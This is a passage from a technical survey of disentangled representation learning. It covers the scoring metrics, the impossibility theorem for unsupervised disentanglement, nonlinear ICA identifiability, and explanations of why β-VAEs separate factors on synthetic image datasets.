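minimality = I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(zⱼ; x)

sufficiency = I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(yᵢ; x)

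Minimality is the share of the latent's information that is about the factor. Sufficiency is the share of the information about the factor that the latent captures. For an overall score, each latent's highest minimality and each factor's highest sufficiency are averaged. Neither formula subtracts the information a second latent carries, so both scores are 1 for the perfect representation of a and b. Minimality also falls when a latent encodes irrelevant detail such as a shadow, which the older scores in the comparison did not detect.

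Both minimality and sufficiency are needed, because minimality would still be 1 if both latents copied a and neither encoded b. Sufficiency would then be 0.77, the average of 1 for a and 0.531 for b. It would be 0.5 if the factors were independent, so correlation makes the loss of a factor look less serious.

Their first test used four artificial factors with five values each and adjustable dependence between them. For perfect representations, minimality and sufficiency stayed at 1 at every level of dependence. The FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and modularity did not reach their maximum under the strongest dependence, while DCI disentanglement and completeness barely changed. The strongest setting is an odd test because their formula then gives all four factors the same value in every sample, which makes it impossible to tell from the data which latent belongs to which factor.

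They also trained 36 encoders on each of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, combining six network designs with six training objectives, and scored them on data with different correlations between factors. Sufficiency remained stably related to how well a classifier could predict factors from a single latent after 1,000 examples, while the relationship weakened sharply for the other scores. This is unsurprising, since sufficiency measures almost the same thing. The result for minimality is more informative. Minimality correlated consistently with a separate measure of whether a latent stays the same when other factors change, whereas most older scores correlated with that measure weakly or even negatively, including when the factors were independent.

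Joshi and colleagues tested scores on encoders defined by formulas instead of trained ones, so any error had to come from the score. With a perfect encoder and at least five factors, MIG fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. T-MEX, a recent score based on conditional independence tests, stayed near 1.

By contrast, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can overstate disentanglement when factors are correlated. It pairs each factor with a different latent and averages the correlations within the pairs. Suppose each of two latents equals its own factor plus half of the other. By the formula Joshi and colleagues derive, MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the encoder is equally entangled in both cases. For correlated factors they recommend R², here the share of the factors' variance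 that a linear model can recover from all the latents together. But R² is also 1 when the latents are the sum and difference of two factors, so it measures whether the factors can be recovered linearly, not whether they are disentangled.

The two papers disagree about how to score entangled encoders. Joshi and colleagues want a score to depend only on the encoder. Almudévar and Ortega want an entangled encoder's score to rise as the factors become more dependent because, they argue, a latent that mixes banana shape with yellow still mostly describes shape. Their approach is reasonable if future images will contain the same correlations. A score that ignores the correlations is a safer guide to how the encoder will handle a red banana.

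### What averages hide

An overall score of 0.67 on the six factors of 3D Shapes can mean that every factor scores 0.67, or that four score 1 and two score 0. A reader who sees only the average can easily miss a single entangled pair of factors.

Mahon and colleagues report one β-TCVAE run on dSprites in which the latent matched to each factor predicted horizontal position with 77% accuracy, vertical position with 75%, shape with 53%, size with 44% and orientation with 14%. The average of 53% matches the accuracy for shape but not for the other factors. The accuracies are also hard to compare with each other, because random guessing would be right one time in three for shape but only one time in forty for orientation.

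Averaging over training runs also hides differences between them. In its first dSprites run, PartedVAE predicted horizontal position with 47% accuracy and vertical position with 13%. In its fourth run, the accuracies were 13% and 48%. The model captured one position much better than the other in each of these runs, but the averages over all five runs, 25% and 18%, suggest that it represents both poorly.

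DCI's weighting can hide a missing factor. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, disentanglement and completeness stay at 1 when an encoder drops some independent factors and represents the rest perfectly. No latent helps predict the missing factors, so they get no weight, and only informativeness falls. In one of their experiments, an encoder that had lost nine of ten factors still got a perfect disentanglement score, but in another the score declined as factors disappeared. The software may explain the difference, because common tree-fitting programs rescale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, which gives weight even to a factor that no latent predicts.

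### Which scores recent papers use

The scores from 2018 are still standard in disentanglement research. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) reports MIG and DCI on Cars3D, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* adds the FactorVAE score. *Decafs* uses all three along with SAP. Researchers in the neighbouring fields of causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA tend to use other metrics. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from those fields, dated 2020 to 2025, and found MCC in 25, R² in 9, DCI in 2 and MIG in none.

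Some of these scores are now used on data without a full grid. *GDLAM* uses MIG, DCI and modularity to compare codes for robot actions. The factors are six dimensions of arm movement and the state of the gripper. If a robot usually closes its gripper at the end of a downward movement, those two factors are correlated, and MIG and modularity will be lower for reasons unrelated to the code.

One way to avoid this problem is to score on different images from those used for training. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains on correlated data and scores on uncorrelated test sets. If a researcher tested the perfect encoder of a and b on equal numbers of images of each of the four combinations, MIG would return to 1. This works only if images of every combination exist or a program can generate them. Some combinations are meaningless when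 one factor exists only if another takes a certain value, so researchers have had to devise separate scores for such factors.

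## Can independent factors be recovered from unlabelled images?

The training objectives described earlier use only images and the assumption that the factors are independent. Such training can reliably find the true factors only if they are identifiable, meaning that no other set of factors fits the images equally well.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then prints "heads" if the number is at least zero and "tails" otherwise. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so setting both to 1 gives 84% heads, and so does setting both to 2. No statistical method can tell these settings apart from the program's output, however long the program runs, because both produce heads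 and tails with the same probabilities.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled images leave independent factors undetermined in a similar way. Their theorem starts from d factors, with d > 1, whose joint density is the product of their separate densities:

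p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d)

For any such distribution there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that map the support onto itself and have these two properties:

- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u
- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u in the support

The first property means that a small change in any factor changes every coordinate of f(z), except perhaps on a set of points with probability zero. In the theorem's terms, z and f(z) are completely entangled. The second property means that f(z) has the same distribution as z, so its coordinates are independent too.

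Suppose that one generator draws images from z, and another receives f(z), undoes f and then draws the same images. Both produce every image with the same probability, so a method that has only the images must compute the same representation in both cases. If that representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z). Any independent continuous factors have infinitely many fully entangled alternatives that give the same images with the same probabilities.

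Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited unlabelled images do not guarantee disentanglement. In classification, by contrast, a method as simple as nearest-neighbour approaches the best possible accuracy with unlimited labelled examples.

### How the proof builds an entangled alternative

The proof constructs f in four steps:

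1. Replace each factor by its rank, the probability of a value at or below it. Ranks are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each rank into a standard Gaussian value. The median becomes 0, for example, and a rank of 0.84 becomes 1.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values together, so that each new value is a mixture of all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which returns the values to their original scales.

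Steps 1, 2 and 4 handle each coordinate separately, so all the mixing happens in step 3. The rotation goes unnoticed because the joint density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the centre, which a rotation preserves. There are infinitely many suitable angles and therefore infinitely many functions f. (The published proof uses reflections, which preserve distances just as well.)

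For example, let z₁ be a disc's horizontal position and z₂ its size, both rescaled to follow independent standard Gaussians. A 45-degree rotation gives

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

If the disc moves right by one unit, y₁ rises by 1/√2, or about 0.71, and y₂ falls by 0.71. If it grows by one unit, both rise by 0.71. Each new coordinate has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Because the new coordinates are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. A decoder can calculate z₁ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2 and z₂ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and draw the same disc.

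Other distributions need the remaining steps. If position and size are uniform between 0 and 1, rotating them directly turns the square of possible values into a diamond, and the new coordinates are dependent. Converting them to Gaussian values before rotating avoids this. A disc with position 0.84 and size 0.5 has Gaussian values of 1 and 0. The rotation gives 0.71 and −0.71, and the last step converts these back to uniform values, 0.76 and 0.24. If only the size increases, to 0.84, the result is 0.92 and 0.5, so both coordinates change. Over all discs, the two coordinates are still uniform and independent.

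### The same ambiguity on a grid

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to dSprites or 3D Shapes, because it assumes that the factors have a density, and a factor with 32 separate values does not have one. A simpler argument leads to much the same conclusion.

A dSprites position is one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells, each with probability 1/1,024. Number the columns a and the rows b from 0 to 31, then reshuffle the cells in any way and read off each cell's new column and row. Every new pair also has probability 1/1,024 = 1/32 × 1/32, so the new coordinates are uniform and independent whatever the reshuffling. One example is

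c = a + b and d = a + 2b

where any result above 31 wraps round to start again at 0. A sprite at a = 5 and b = 10 gets the coordinates 15 and 25. One step to the right changes them to 16 and 26, and one step up from the original position changes them to 16 and 27. Nothing is lost, since b = d − c and a = 2c − d, with the same wrapping.

There are 1,024! reshufflings, or about 10²⁶⁴⁰, whereas the family in the theorem is infinite. In only 2 × (32!)² of these reshufflings, or about 10⁷¹, does each new coordinate depend on a single old one.

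A preference for smoothness would not remove the ambiguity, although most reshufflings scatter neighbouring positions across the grid and would be hard for a neural network to learn. For two uniform factors, the smooth function f in the theorem preserves area, so it sends any k cells to a region with the area of k cells, which must overlap at least k cells. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, each cell can then be paired with a cell that its image overlaps, without using any partner twice. This pairing is a reshuffling that roughly follows the smooth entangled map.

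The equal frequencies make the problem worse. Suppose two independent coins land heads 60% and 70% of the time. The four outcomes then have probabilities of 42%, 18%, 28% and 12%, and the only ways to recode them as two independent binary factors are to swap the coins or to swap heads and tails. Independence would therefore be enough to identify these coins. In dSprites and 3D Shapes, every combination is equally common, so the frequencies can't be used to identify the factors in this way.

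### Nonlinear independent component analysis

Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA) had discovered this ambiguity two decades earlier. In linear ICA, every measurement is a weighted sum of independent sources, as when several microphones record several speakers. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain in their review that the sources can be recovered, up to order and scale, if they are not Gaussian. If they are Gaussian, a rotation leaves the data unchanged, as in the disc example.

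Pixels are not weighted sums of an object's position and size, so images require the nonlinear version. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that without limits on how the sources can mix, there are always infinitely many solutions. One construction takes any two measurements, x₁ and x₂, keeps x₁ as the first component, and replaces x₂ with its rank among all observations with the same x₁. This rank is uniform whatever x₁ is, so the two components are independent. But x₁ may be a thorough mixture of the sources, so independent components need not be the sources themselves. Non-Gaussian sources no longer help, because a nonlinear function can give a component any distribution.

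Locatello and colleagues describe their theorem as perhaps unsurprising and acknowledge the earlier work. Their new contribution, in their view, is the explicit construction of alternatives that are completely entangled with the original factors. The 1999 paper also showed that, with two sources and some further assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally.

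### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that, for arbitrary generators, independence and unlabelled images are not enough to recover the factors. It doesn't show that disentanglement must fail on a particular data set. Locatello and colleagues stress that real generators may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. They argue that the bias must be present in the model, so that training settles on particular solutions, and in the data, so that these solutions match the true factors.

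The theorem also does not show that training is equally likely to reach every alternative. A network might represent position and size separately, rather than mixing them, because of how these factors change the pixels. An entangled alternative retains all the information about the factors because f is one-to-one, so a classifier that uses all the latents may still do well.

The theorem also does not identify which set of factors is the true one. Duan and colleagues pointed out that even exact labels reflect an arbitrary choice of factors.

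### More than 14,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the usual methods have helpful biases in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models for the 2019 paper and extended the study to 14,400 in *A Sober Look*, covering every combination of six methods, six penalty strengths per method, 50 random seeds and eight data sets. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's initial weights.

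Three of the methods are the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. AnnealedVAE gradually allows the latents to carry more information, so that the network can learn one factor at a time. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise covariance between latents. DIP-VAE-I uses the encoder's mean outputs, while DIP-VAE-II also accounts for the encoder's noise. The data sets are dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D, SmallNORB, MPI3D and three versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or pieces of *The Scream*. All the models used the same convolutional network design with ten latents.

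Locatello and colleagues list as a limitation that the factors in all eight data sets are independent and uniformly distributed. This also means that correlated factors cannot explain the reported failures.

#### Independence of samples and means

In the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty reduced the total correlation of latents sampled from the encoder's distribution, as intended, but substantially increased the total correlation of the encoder's means, which researchers usually use as the representation. FactorVAE showed a milder form of the same effect. DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises covariance between the means, kept their total correlation low.

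Sampling noise can make two latents nearly uncorrelated even when their means are perfectly correlated. Suppose both means equal 0.1 times the same standard Gaussian signal, and sampling adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99 to each. The samples then have a correlation of only 0.01.

#### Method, penalty strength and chance

The six methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. According to the 2019 and 2020 papers, the choice of method explains 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explain 59%, and the remaining 41% is due to the random seed. On Cars3D, a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

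The two averages seem to come from the smaller study, because they match its six scores and seven data sets. The detailed breakdown in *A Sober Look*, which adds MPI3D and a seventh score, averages 43% for method alone and 64% for method and strength:

| Data | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 41% | 65% |
| 3D Shapes | 24% | 59% |
| All eight data sets | 43% | 64% |

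Even by the larger figures, more than a third of the variance is due to chance. The share due to penalty strength depends partly on the range of strengths tested, which Locatello and colleagues fixed in advance.

Large differences between seeds are expected if the training objective has more than one best solution. But they are not direct evidence for the theorem, because training can also end at different solutions when only one is best.

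#### Choosing a good model without labels

If some runs succeed by luck, a researcher needs a way to recognise them. The disentanglement scores require the true factor values, so they cannot be used for this in an unsupervised setting. Locatello and colleagues tried three alternatives.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" (Locatello et al., 2019) looked for a rule of thumb, such as a penalty strength that works well everywhere, and found none. It also compared the disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, including reconstruction error and total correlation, and found some correlations but no clear pattern.

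The third approach was to find good settings on a labelled data set and reuse them elsewhere. Over 10,000 trials, they counted how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model with the same seed:

| | Same data set, new seed | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Settings transferred to a new data set did only modestly better than a random choice, which would succeed about half the time. This advantage almost disappeared when the score changed as well. Good settings transferred consistently from dSprites only to its randomly coloured version. Even with an ideal setting, the researcher would not have known which of its 50 runs had gone well.

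#### Disagreement between scores

Most disentanglement scores, with modularity the main exception, agreed closely on dSprites and some of its variants but only mildly on the other data sets. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on 3D Shapes that look about equally disentangled when one latent changes at a time. The first model has a higher MIG than the second (0.66 versus 0.33) but a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 versus 0.94).

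Computing a score twice from 10,000 examples gave similar results, but scores computed from 100 examples were much less stable. This is a problem for selecting models with only a few labels.

#### Usefulness for later tasks

One argument for disentanglement is that later tasks should need fewer labelled examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. They divided the accuracy after training on 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a higher ratio means the classifier came closer to its 10,000-example accuracy with only 100.

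Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The clearest exception was 3D Shapes, where models with higher MIG or DCI disentanglement had higher ratios when the classifier used trees. Accuracy itself rose with most scores on the dSprites family and to some extent on 3D Shapes, but the scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains rather than how it is arranged.

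The ratio can be high even when accuracy is low. A representation that gives 30% accuracy after both 100 and 10,000 examples gets a perfect ratio. Some AnnealedVAE models on *The Scream* backgrounds scored well for this reason.

The negative result applies to one kind of task, predicting the factors, and to models that often failed to disentangle them. A classifier that can combine several latents can predict a factor that has no latent of its own. Locatello and colleagues cite other experiments in which disentanglement helped with abstract visual reasoning and with reducing the influence of sensitive attributes on predictions.

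### Ways round the theorem

Researchers can escape the theorem by adding information to the images or by restricting the generator.

#### Labels and other auxiliary variables

The simplest extra information is a small number of factor labels. Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labels for roughly 0.01–0.5% of the images were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven data sets, and that the labels could be imprecise. For dSprites, 0.01% is about 74 images.

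An auxiliary variable u, such as the time of a recording or a class label, need not describe the factors directly, but the factors must be independent once u is known and their distributions must change sufficiently with u. In the disc example, suppose that position and size both have a variance of 1 in one set of images, but position has a variance of 4 in another. The rotated coordinates are independent in the first set but have a covariance of ½(1 − 4) = −1.5 in the second, which rules out the rotation. Ruling out every nonlinear alternative requires more variation than this.

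In his annotated *Publications*, Hyvärinen describes a 2016 method based on time structure as his first nonlinear ICA method with a proof of identifiability. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes how later researchers generalised the idea to other auxiliary variables, then built it into VAEs by making the prior depend on those variables. It extends the approach to models conditioned on attributes and examines when what these models learn carries over to attributes absent from training.

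Methods that use a label to separate the other factors gain little from a full grid of factor combinations. In dSprites, for example, positions and sizes have the same distribution for every shape, so the shape label doesn't help separate position from size.

#### Pairs of images

Pairs of images that share some factors can provide weak supervision, even if the shared factors are unlabelled. Suppose two images show a disc of the same size in different positions. The true description changes in one coordinate between them, while a rotated description, which mixes size and position, changes in both. Preferring descriptions in which few coordinates change can therefore help distinguish the true description from the rotated one. Locatello's thesis includes a proof that a setting of this kind is identifiable. Successive video frames may provide suitable pairs if only some of the factors change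 between them.

*Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) applies the idea to pairs of trajectories from the same system that share all the factors but start from different conditions. It claims that the factors are then identifiable up to order and sign. But trajectories that share every factor also share every rotated combination of factors, so this pairing can separate the factors from the starting conditions but not, by itself, from each other.

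*Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) also uses paired views. It assumes particular latent distributions and recovers the latents up to an affine map. Affine maps include rotations, so the recovered latents could still be the sum and difference of position and size. Linear ICA could then separate the factors if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

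#### Restricted generators

The remaining approach needs no extra data but assumes something about how factors change the image. Matthes and colleagues, whose definition of disentanglement appeared earlier, take this approach, as does *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, which assumes that different factors change the pixels in orthogonal ways. This means that if the changes two factors cause in each pixel are multiplied together, the products sum to zero over all pixels. The paper claims that this leaves only a fixed rotation undetermined, which independence then resolves as in linear ICA, provided that at most one factor is Gaussian.

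This is compatible with the theorem because it excludes most generators and, at least in part, dSprites. If an ellipse leans to the right at 45 degrees, most of its outline faces the lower right or the upper left. Moving it right turns pixels white on the lower right and black on the upper left, while moving it up mostly does the opposite. Multiplying the two changes at each pixel and adding the products gives a negative number, so horizontal and vertical position are not orthogonal for this sprite.

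Most of these guarantees assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) addresses how many samples recovery takes in practice. Factors that influence one another can't be assumed independent, and *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) describes recovering them without any supervision as still an open problem.

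## Why do unsupervised methods still score well on these datasets?

Some models separate the factors of these datasets without labels, although the impossibility theorem shows that unlabelled images and independence cannot guarantee it. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) report in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that β-VAEs trained on 3D Shapes reached an average MIG of 0.60, while ordinary autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images without noise or a prior, averaged 0.06. The theorem's entangled alternatives are just as independent as the true factors, so something else must align the β-VAEs' latent variables with the true factors. Researchers have looked for the cause in the VAE's noise and in how the factors change the pixels.

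### Encoder noise and principal components

The VAE objective would have no preferred axes if the encoder could output any Gaussian distribution. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that one could then rotate the latents and let the decoder undo the rotation without changing the objective, because a standard Gaussian prior is the same in every direction. Actual encoders output only one variance per latent, so the noise in each latent is independent of the noise in the others. Researchers presumably chose this restriction to simplify the calculations, but it makes the loss lower for some axes than for others.

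Noise in a latent worsens the reconstruction, especially if the latent has a large effect on the image. The encoder can reduce the noise, but this raises the Kullback–Leibler penalty. For the latents that a trained model uses, the noise-dependent part of the penalty is approximately the sum of −log σ², where σ² is a latent's noise variance. If this sum is fixed, the reconstruction is best when the latents with the largest effects get the least noise.

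Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latents, x and y, into three pixel values: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. A unit change in x moves the pixels by a squared distance of 16 + 9 + 25 = 50, while a unit change in y moves them by 3. The average squared error due to noise is therefore

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

If the product of the two variances is fixed at 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder compensates, the squared effects become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to 2√(30.5 × 22.5) = 52.4. The rotated latents contain the same information, but both now have a large effect on the image, so noise in either one adds substantial error.

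Rotating the original axes by about 5 degrees in the right direction lowers the error to 23.2, the minimum for this decoder. At that angle, the two latents change the pixels in orthogonal ways. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the optimum always has this property for small changes around each image.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A VAE does something similar around each image. Zietlow and colleagues strengthened the comparison by proving that, under a simplified objective, the latents of a linear VAE align with the principal components. On this account, a β-VAE disentangles factors that change the pixels in orthogonal ways and by different amounts.

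The factors must change the image by different amounts, because two orthogonal effects of equal size leave the choice of axes open. If x and y both had a squared effect of 25, every rotation would give the same minimum error of 50. Sliding a disc sideways changes as many pixels as sliding it upwards, so a difference in effect size cannot explain why β-VAEs separate a disc's horizontal and vertical positions. The square range of permitted positions in dSprites may explain that separation.

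To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise. On dSprites, its average score on an adjusted version of MIG was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the usual β-VAE and 0.09 for an ordinary autoencoder. Its decoder was also much further from local orthogonality, with a distance of 1.73, compared with 0.76 for the usual β-VAE and 1.86 for a random decoder. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those closer to orthogonality tended to have higher disentanglement scores. This is good evidence that the restriction on the noise matters, although the proof holds parts of the model fixed and so doesn't describe all of training.

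### Small changes to the images

If VAEs depend on local variation in the pixels, it should be possible to disrupt their disentanglement by altering the images without changing the factors. Zietlow and colleagues tried this on dSprites and 3D Shapes. They trained several β-VAEs on the original images and used MIG to pick out the most and least disentangled. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern, computed from the factor values, to each image. The pattern had to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled latents and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled ones.

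The pattern changed each pixel by at most 0.1 in dSprites and 0.175 in 3D Shapes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every combination of factor values still appeared once, so the factors remained independent. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size. The average MIG over ten runs was:

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Noise |
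|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, the pattern lowered the score of every VAE by more than half, while random noise slightly raised it. The β-VAE's score fell close to the ordinary autoencoder's 0.06. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because random noise also lowered the scores of all four VAEs and lowered FactorVAE's more than the pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise hides the small pixel changes caused by less important factors such as orientation.

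The last two methods in the table also use information about time. SlowVAE assumes that few factors change much between successive images, and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) learns to distinguish real successive pairs from shuffled ones. Each has a proof of identifiability under its own assumptions. PCL, which is not a VAE, scored about the same on the altered images as on the originals, so the pattern had not destroyed the information about the factors. SlowVAE's score fell despite its proof, which suggests that its success on the original images depended partly on the same local structure that the other VAEs relied on.

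The size of the drop depends on the metric. On 3D Shapes, the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement fell from 0.73 to 0.43, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.56. Retuning did little to restore MIG. A much stronger penalty helped somewhat, but mainly once the models had begun to use too few latents to represent all the factors.

The alteration is also adversarial, since Zietlow and colleagues used the factor labels to choose the models and then optimised the pattern against the disentangled model. The experiment shows that independent factors are not enough for these VAEs to succeed, but it does not measure how often ordinary images contain misleading variation. They also leave open whether real images have the helpful structure of the original data sets.

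### Distances between pixels

The reconstruction loss also gives VAEs information about the factors. Michlo, Klein and James (2022) explain how in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*. Encoder noise can make the latents of two images overlap, and the decoder then sometimes reconstructs the wrong image. This mistake adds less to the loss when the images have similar pixels, so training places similar images close together in the latent space.

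If a white square 8 pixels wide moves sideways by one pixel on a black background, 16 pixels change, 8 along each vertical edge. A two-pixel move changes 32, and an eight-pixel move changes 128. Pixel distance therefore puts nearby positions in the right order without any labels. Moves longer than eight pixels also change 128, because the old and new squares no longer overlap.

Michlo and colleagues compared the average pixel distance between images with the number of steps between their factor values. In the standard synthetic sets the two measures often correspond, and the distances inside a trained β-VAE follow the pixel distances. In Cars3D the correspondence is poor, which they suggest may explain the generally lower scores on that dataset. Pixel distance may also explain why Higgins and colleagues needed small steps in their 2016 experiments. With small steps, neighbouring images overlap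 and the loss can order them.

To remove this help, Michlo and colleagues built a data set in which moving an object to any other position changes the pixels by the same amount. They compare the object to a chess piece that only ever stands in the middle of a square. A person can easily describe the factors, but pixel distance is no guide to which positions are neighbours. The VAE methods they tested failed to disentangle this data set until Michlo and colleagues changed the reconstruction loss so that distances between images reflected the factors again.

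These experiments support the claim that distances matter, but distances alone cannot determine the axes because, as Michlo and colleagues acknowledge, rotating the latents leaves every distance between them unchanged. Pixel distance can explain why a VAE places images with similar object positions and sizes near each other. The restricted encoder noise can then explain why one latent follows position and another follows size.

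Moving a sprite in larger steps or adding a faint pattern doesn't change the factors or their independence, but either change can sharply reduce disentanglement. A high score on dSprites or 3D Shapes may therefore reflect how the program draws the images rather than a general ability to find independent factors.

### Local isometry

Geometry can also support a proof of recovery for a method that is not a VAE. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume that the generator is a local isometry, which means that equal small steps in the factors produce equal changes in the image. If J(z) is the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each factor, the condition is

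J(z)ᵀJ(z) = I for every z

The diagonal entries of the identity matrix I are ones, which means that a small step in any factor moves the image by the same distance. The zeros elsewhere mean that different factors change the pixels in orthogonal directions.

Equal effects are exactly the case in which the PCA argument finds no preferred axes, so Horan and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian. Their method has three steps:

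1. Find the nearest neighbours of each image by pixel distance and apply PCA within each neighbourhood.
2. Fit these local descriptions together into one map of the whole data set. With unlimited data, this recovers the factors up to a linear transformation.
3. Apply linear ICA, which undoes the remaining linear mixing.

The first two steps use only geometry. The third uses independence, which is enough here because no nonlinear mixing remains. Horan and colleagues demonstrate this with 3,000 images of a white square in random positions. The second step produces a slanted map of the positions, and the third step, ICA, aligns the map's axes with the horizontal and vertical directions.

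The theorem allows two departures from strict isometry. Each factor may have its own scale, so position could be recorded as its logarithm, and the isometry may hold for a fixed linear mixture of the rescaled factors instead of the factors themselves. The second allowance covers the leaning ellipse described earlier, because a single linear correction makes its horizontal and vertical movements orthogonal at every position. If the ellipse can also rotate, the correction changes with its orientation, so no fixed mixture is enough. The full dSprites set therefore does not meet the condition, even though Horan and colleagues cite earlier proofs of local isometry for simple moving and rotating objects.

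Horan and colleagues also tested the method on eight sets of realistic images made with StyleGAN, an image-generating neural network. Each set had two independent, uniformly distributed factors, such as the pose and colour of a cat. The method recovered the factors in all eight sets. On one set of cats, its MCC was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one type of autoencoder. The baseline autoencoders, including a β-VAE, generally did no better than plain PCA, though Horan and colleagues did not tune them exhaustively. On that cat set, the VAE's latents had also collapsed towards the prior, so choosing the wrong axes does not fully explain its failure.

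The amount of data is a serious limit. With two factors, 3,000 images correspond to about 55 values of each. The same density with five factors would take 55⁵, or about 500 million, images, but dSprites has only 737,280. Horan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes unlimited data and that methods of this type can fail when images are sparse.

They also point out that any smooth set of images has a nearly isometric description, but this description need not use the factors a person has in mind.

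Newer work relaxes the geometric condition. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* drops equal effects but keeps orthogonality. It separates the local question of how factors change the image from the global question of how the factor values are distributed. It also suggests that VAEs succeed on synthetic data because those data meet its assumptions. Matthes and colleagues treat orthogonal effects as one of a wider class of conditions on the generator.

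*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if different training runs give consistent results. It is structurally identifiable if the results also match the process that generated the data. Consistency across random seeds therefore does not prove that a model has found the true factors.

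For their structural result, Nelson and colleagues assume that the generator is bi-Lipschitz. This means that the distance between two images is always between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum multiple of the distance between their factor values. The condition allows more distortion than local isometry, but it still fails if hue is represented as a number from 0 to 1, because values near 0 and values near 1 give nearly identical images.

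### Why independent hue and size are not isometric

Gupta and colleagues show that local isometry fails even for one coloured object on a black background, with its hue and its size s drawn independently. As described earlier, the effect of hue grows with s, because it alters every covered pixel, while the effect of size grows with √s, because it alters only a thin band of fixed width along the outline. The ratio is

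effect of hue / effect of size ∝ s / √s = √s

In the experiments, the largest object is twice as wide as the smallest, so the ratio changes by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The measured effect of size on rendered images grew roughly with s to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. The exponent depends on how the program draws edges. For example, in a smooth model where the band widens with the object, the effect of size is constant, but the effect of hue still grows with s, so isometry fails there too.

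Rescaling the factors cannot fix this. A new hue scale can depend only on hue, so it applies equally to small and large objects, and a step in hue still has twice the effect on an object twice as wide. Rescaling size can make the effects of hue and size equal at every point, but both still grow with the object's size. The guarantee of Horan and colleagues therefore does not apply, though a different assumption might still identify the factors.

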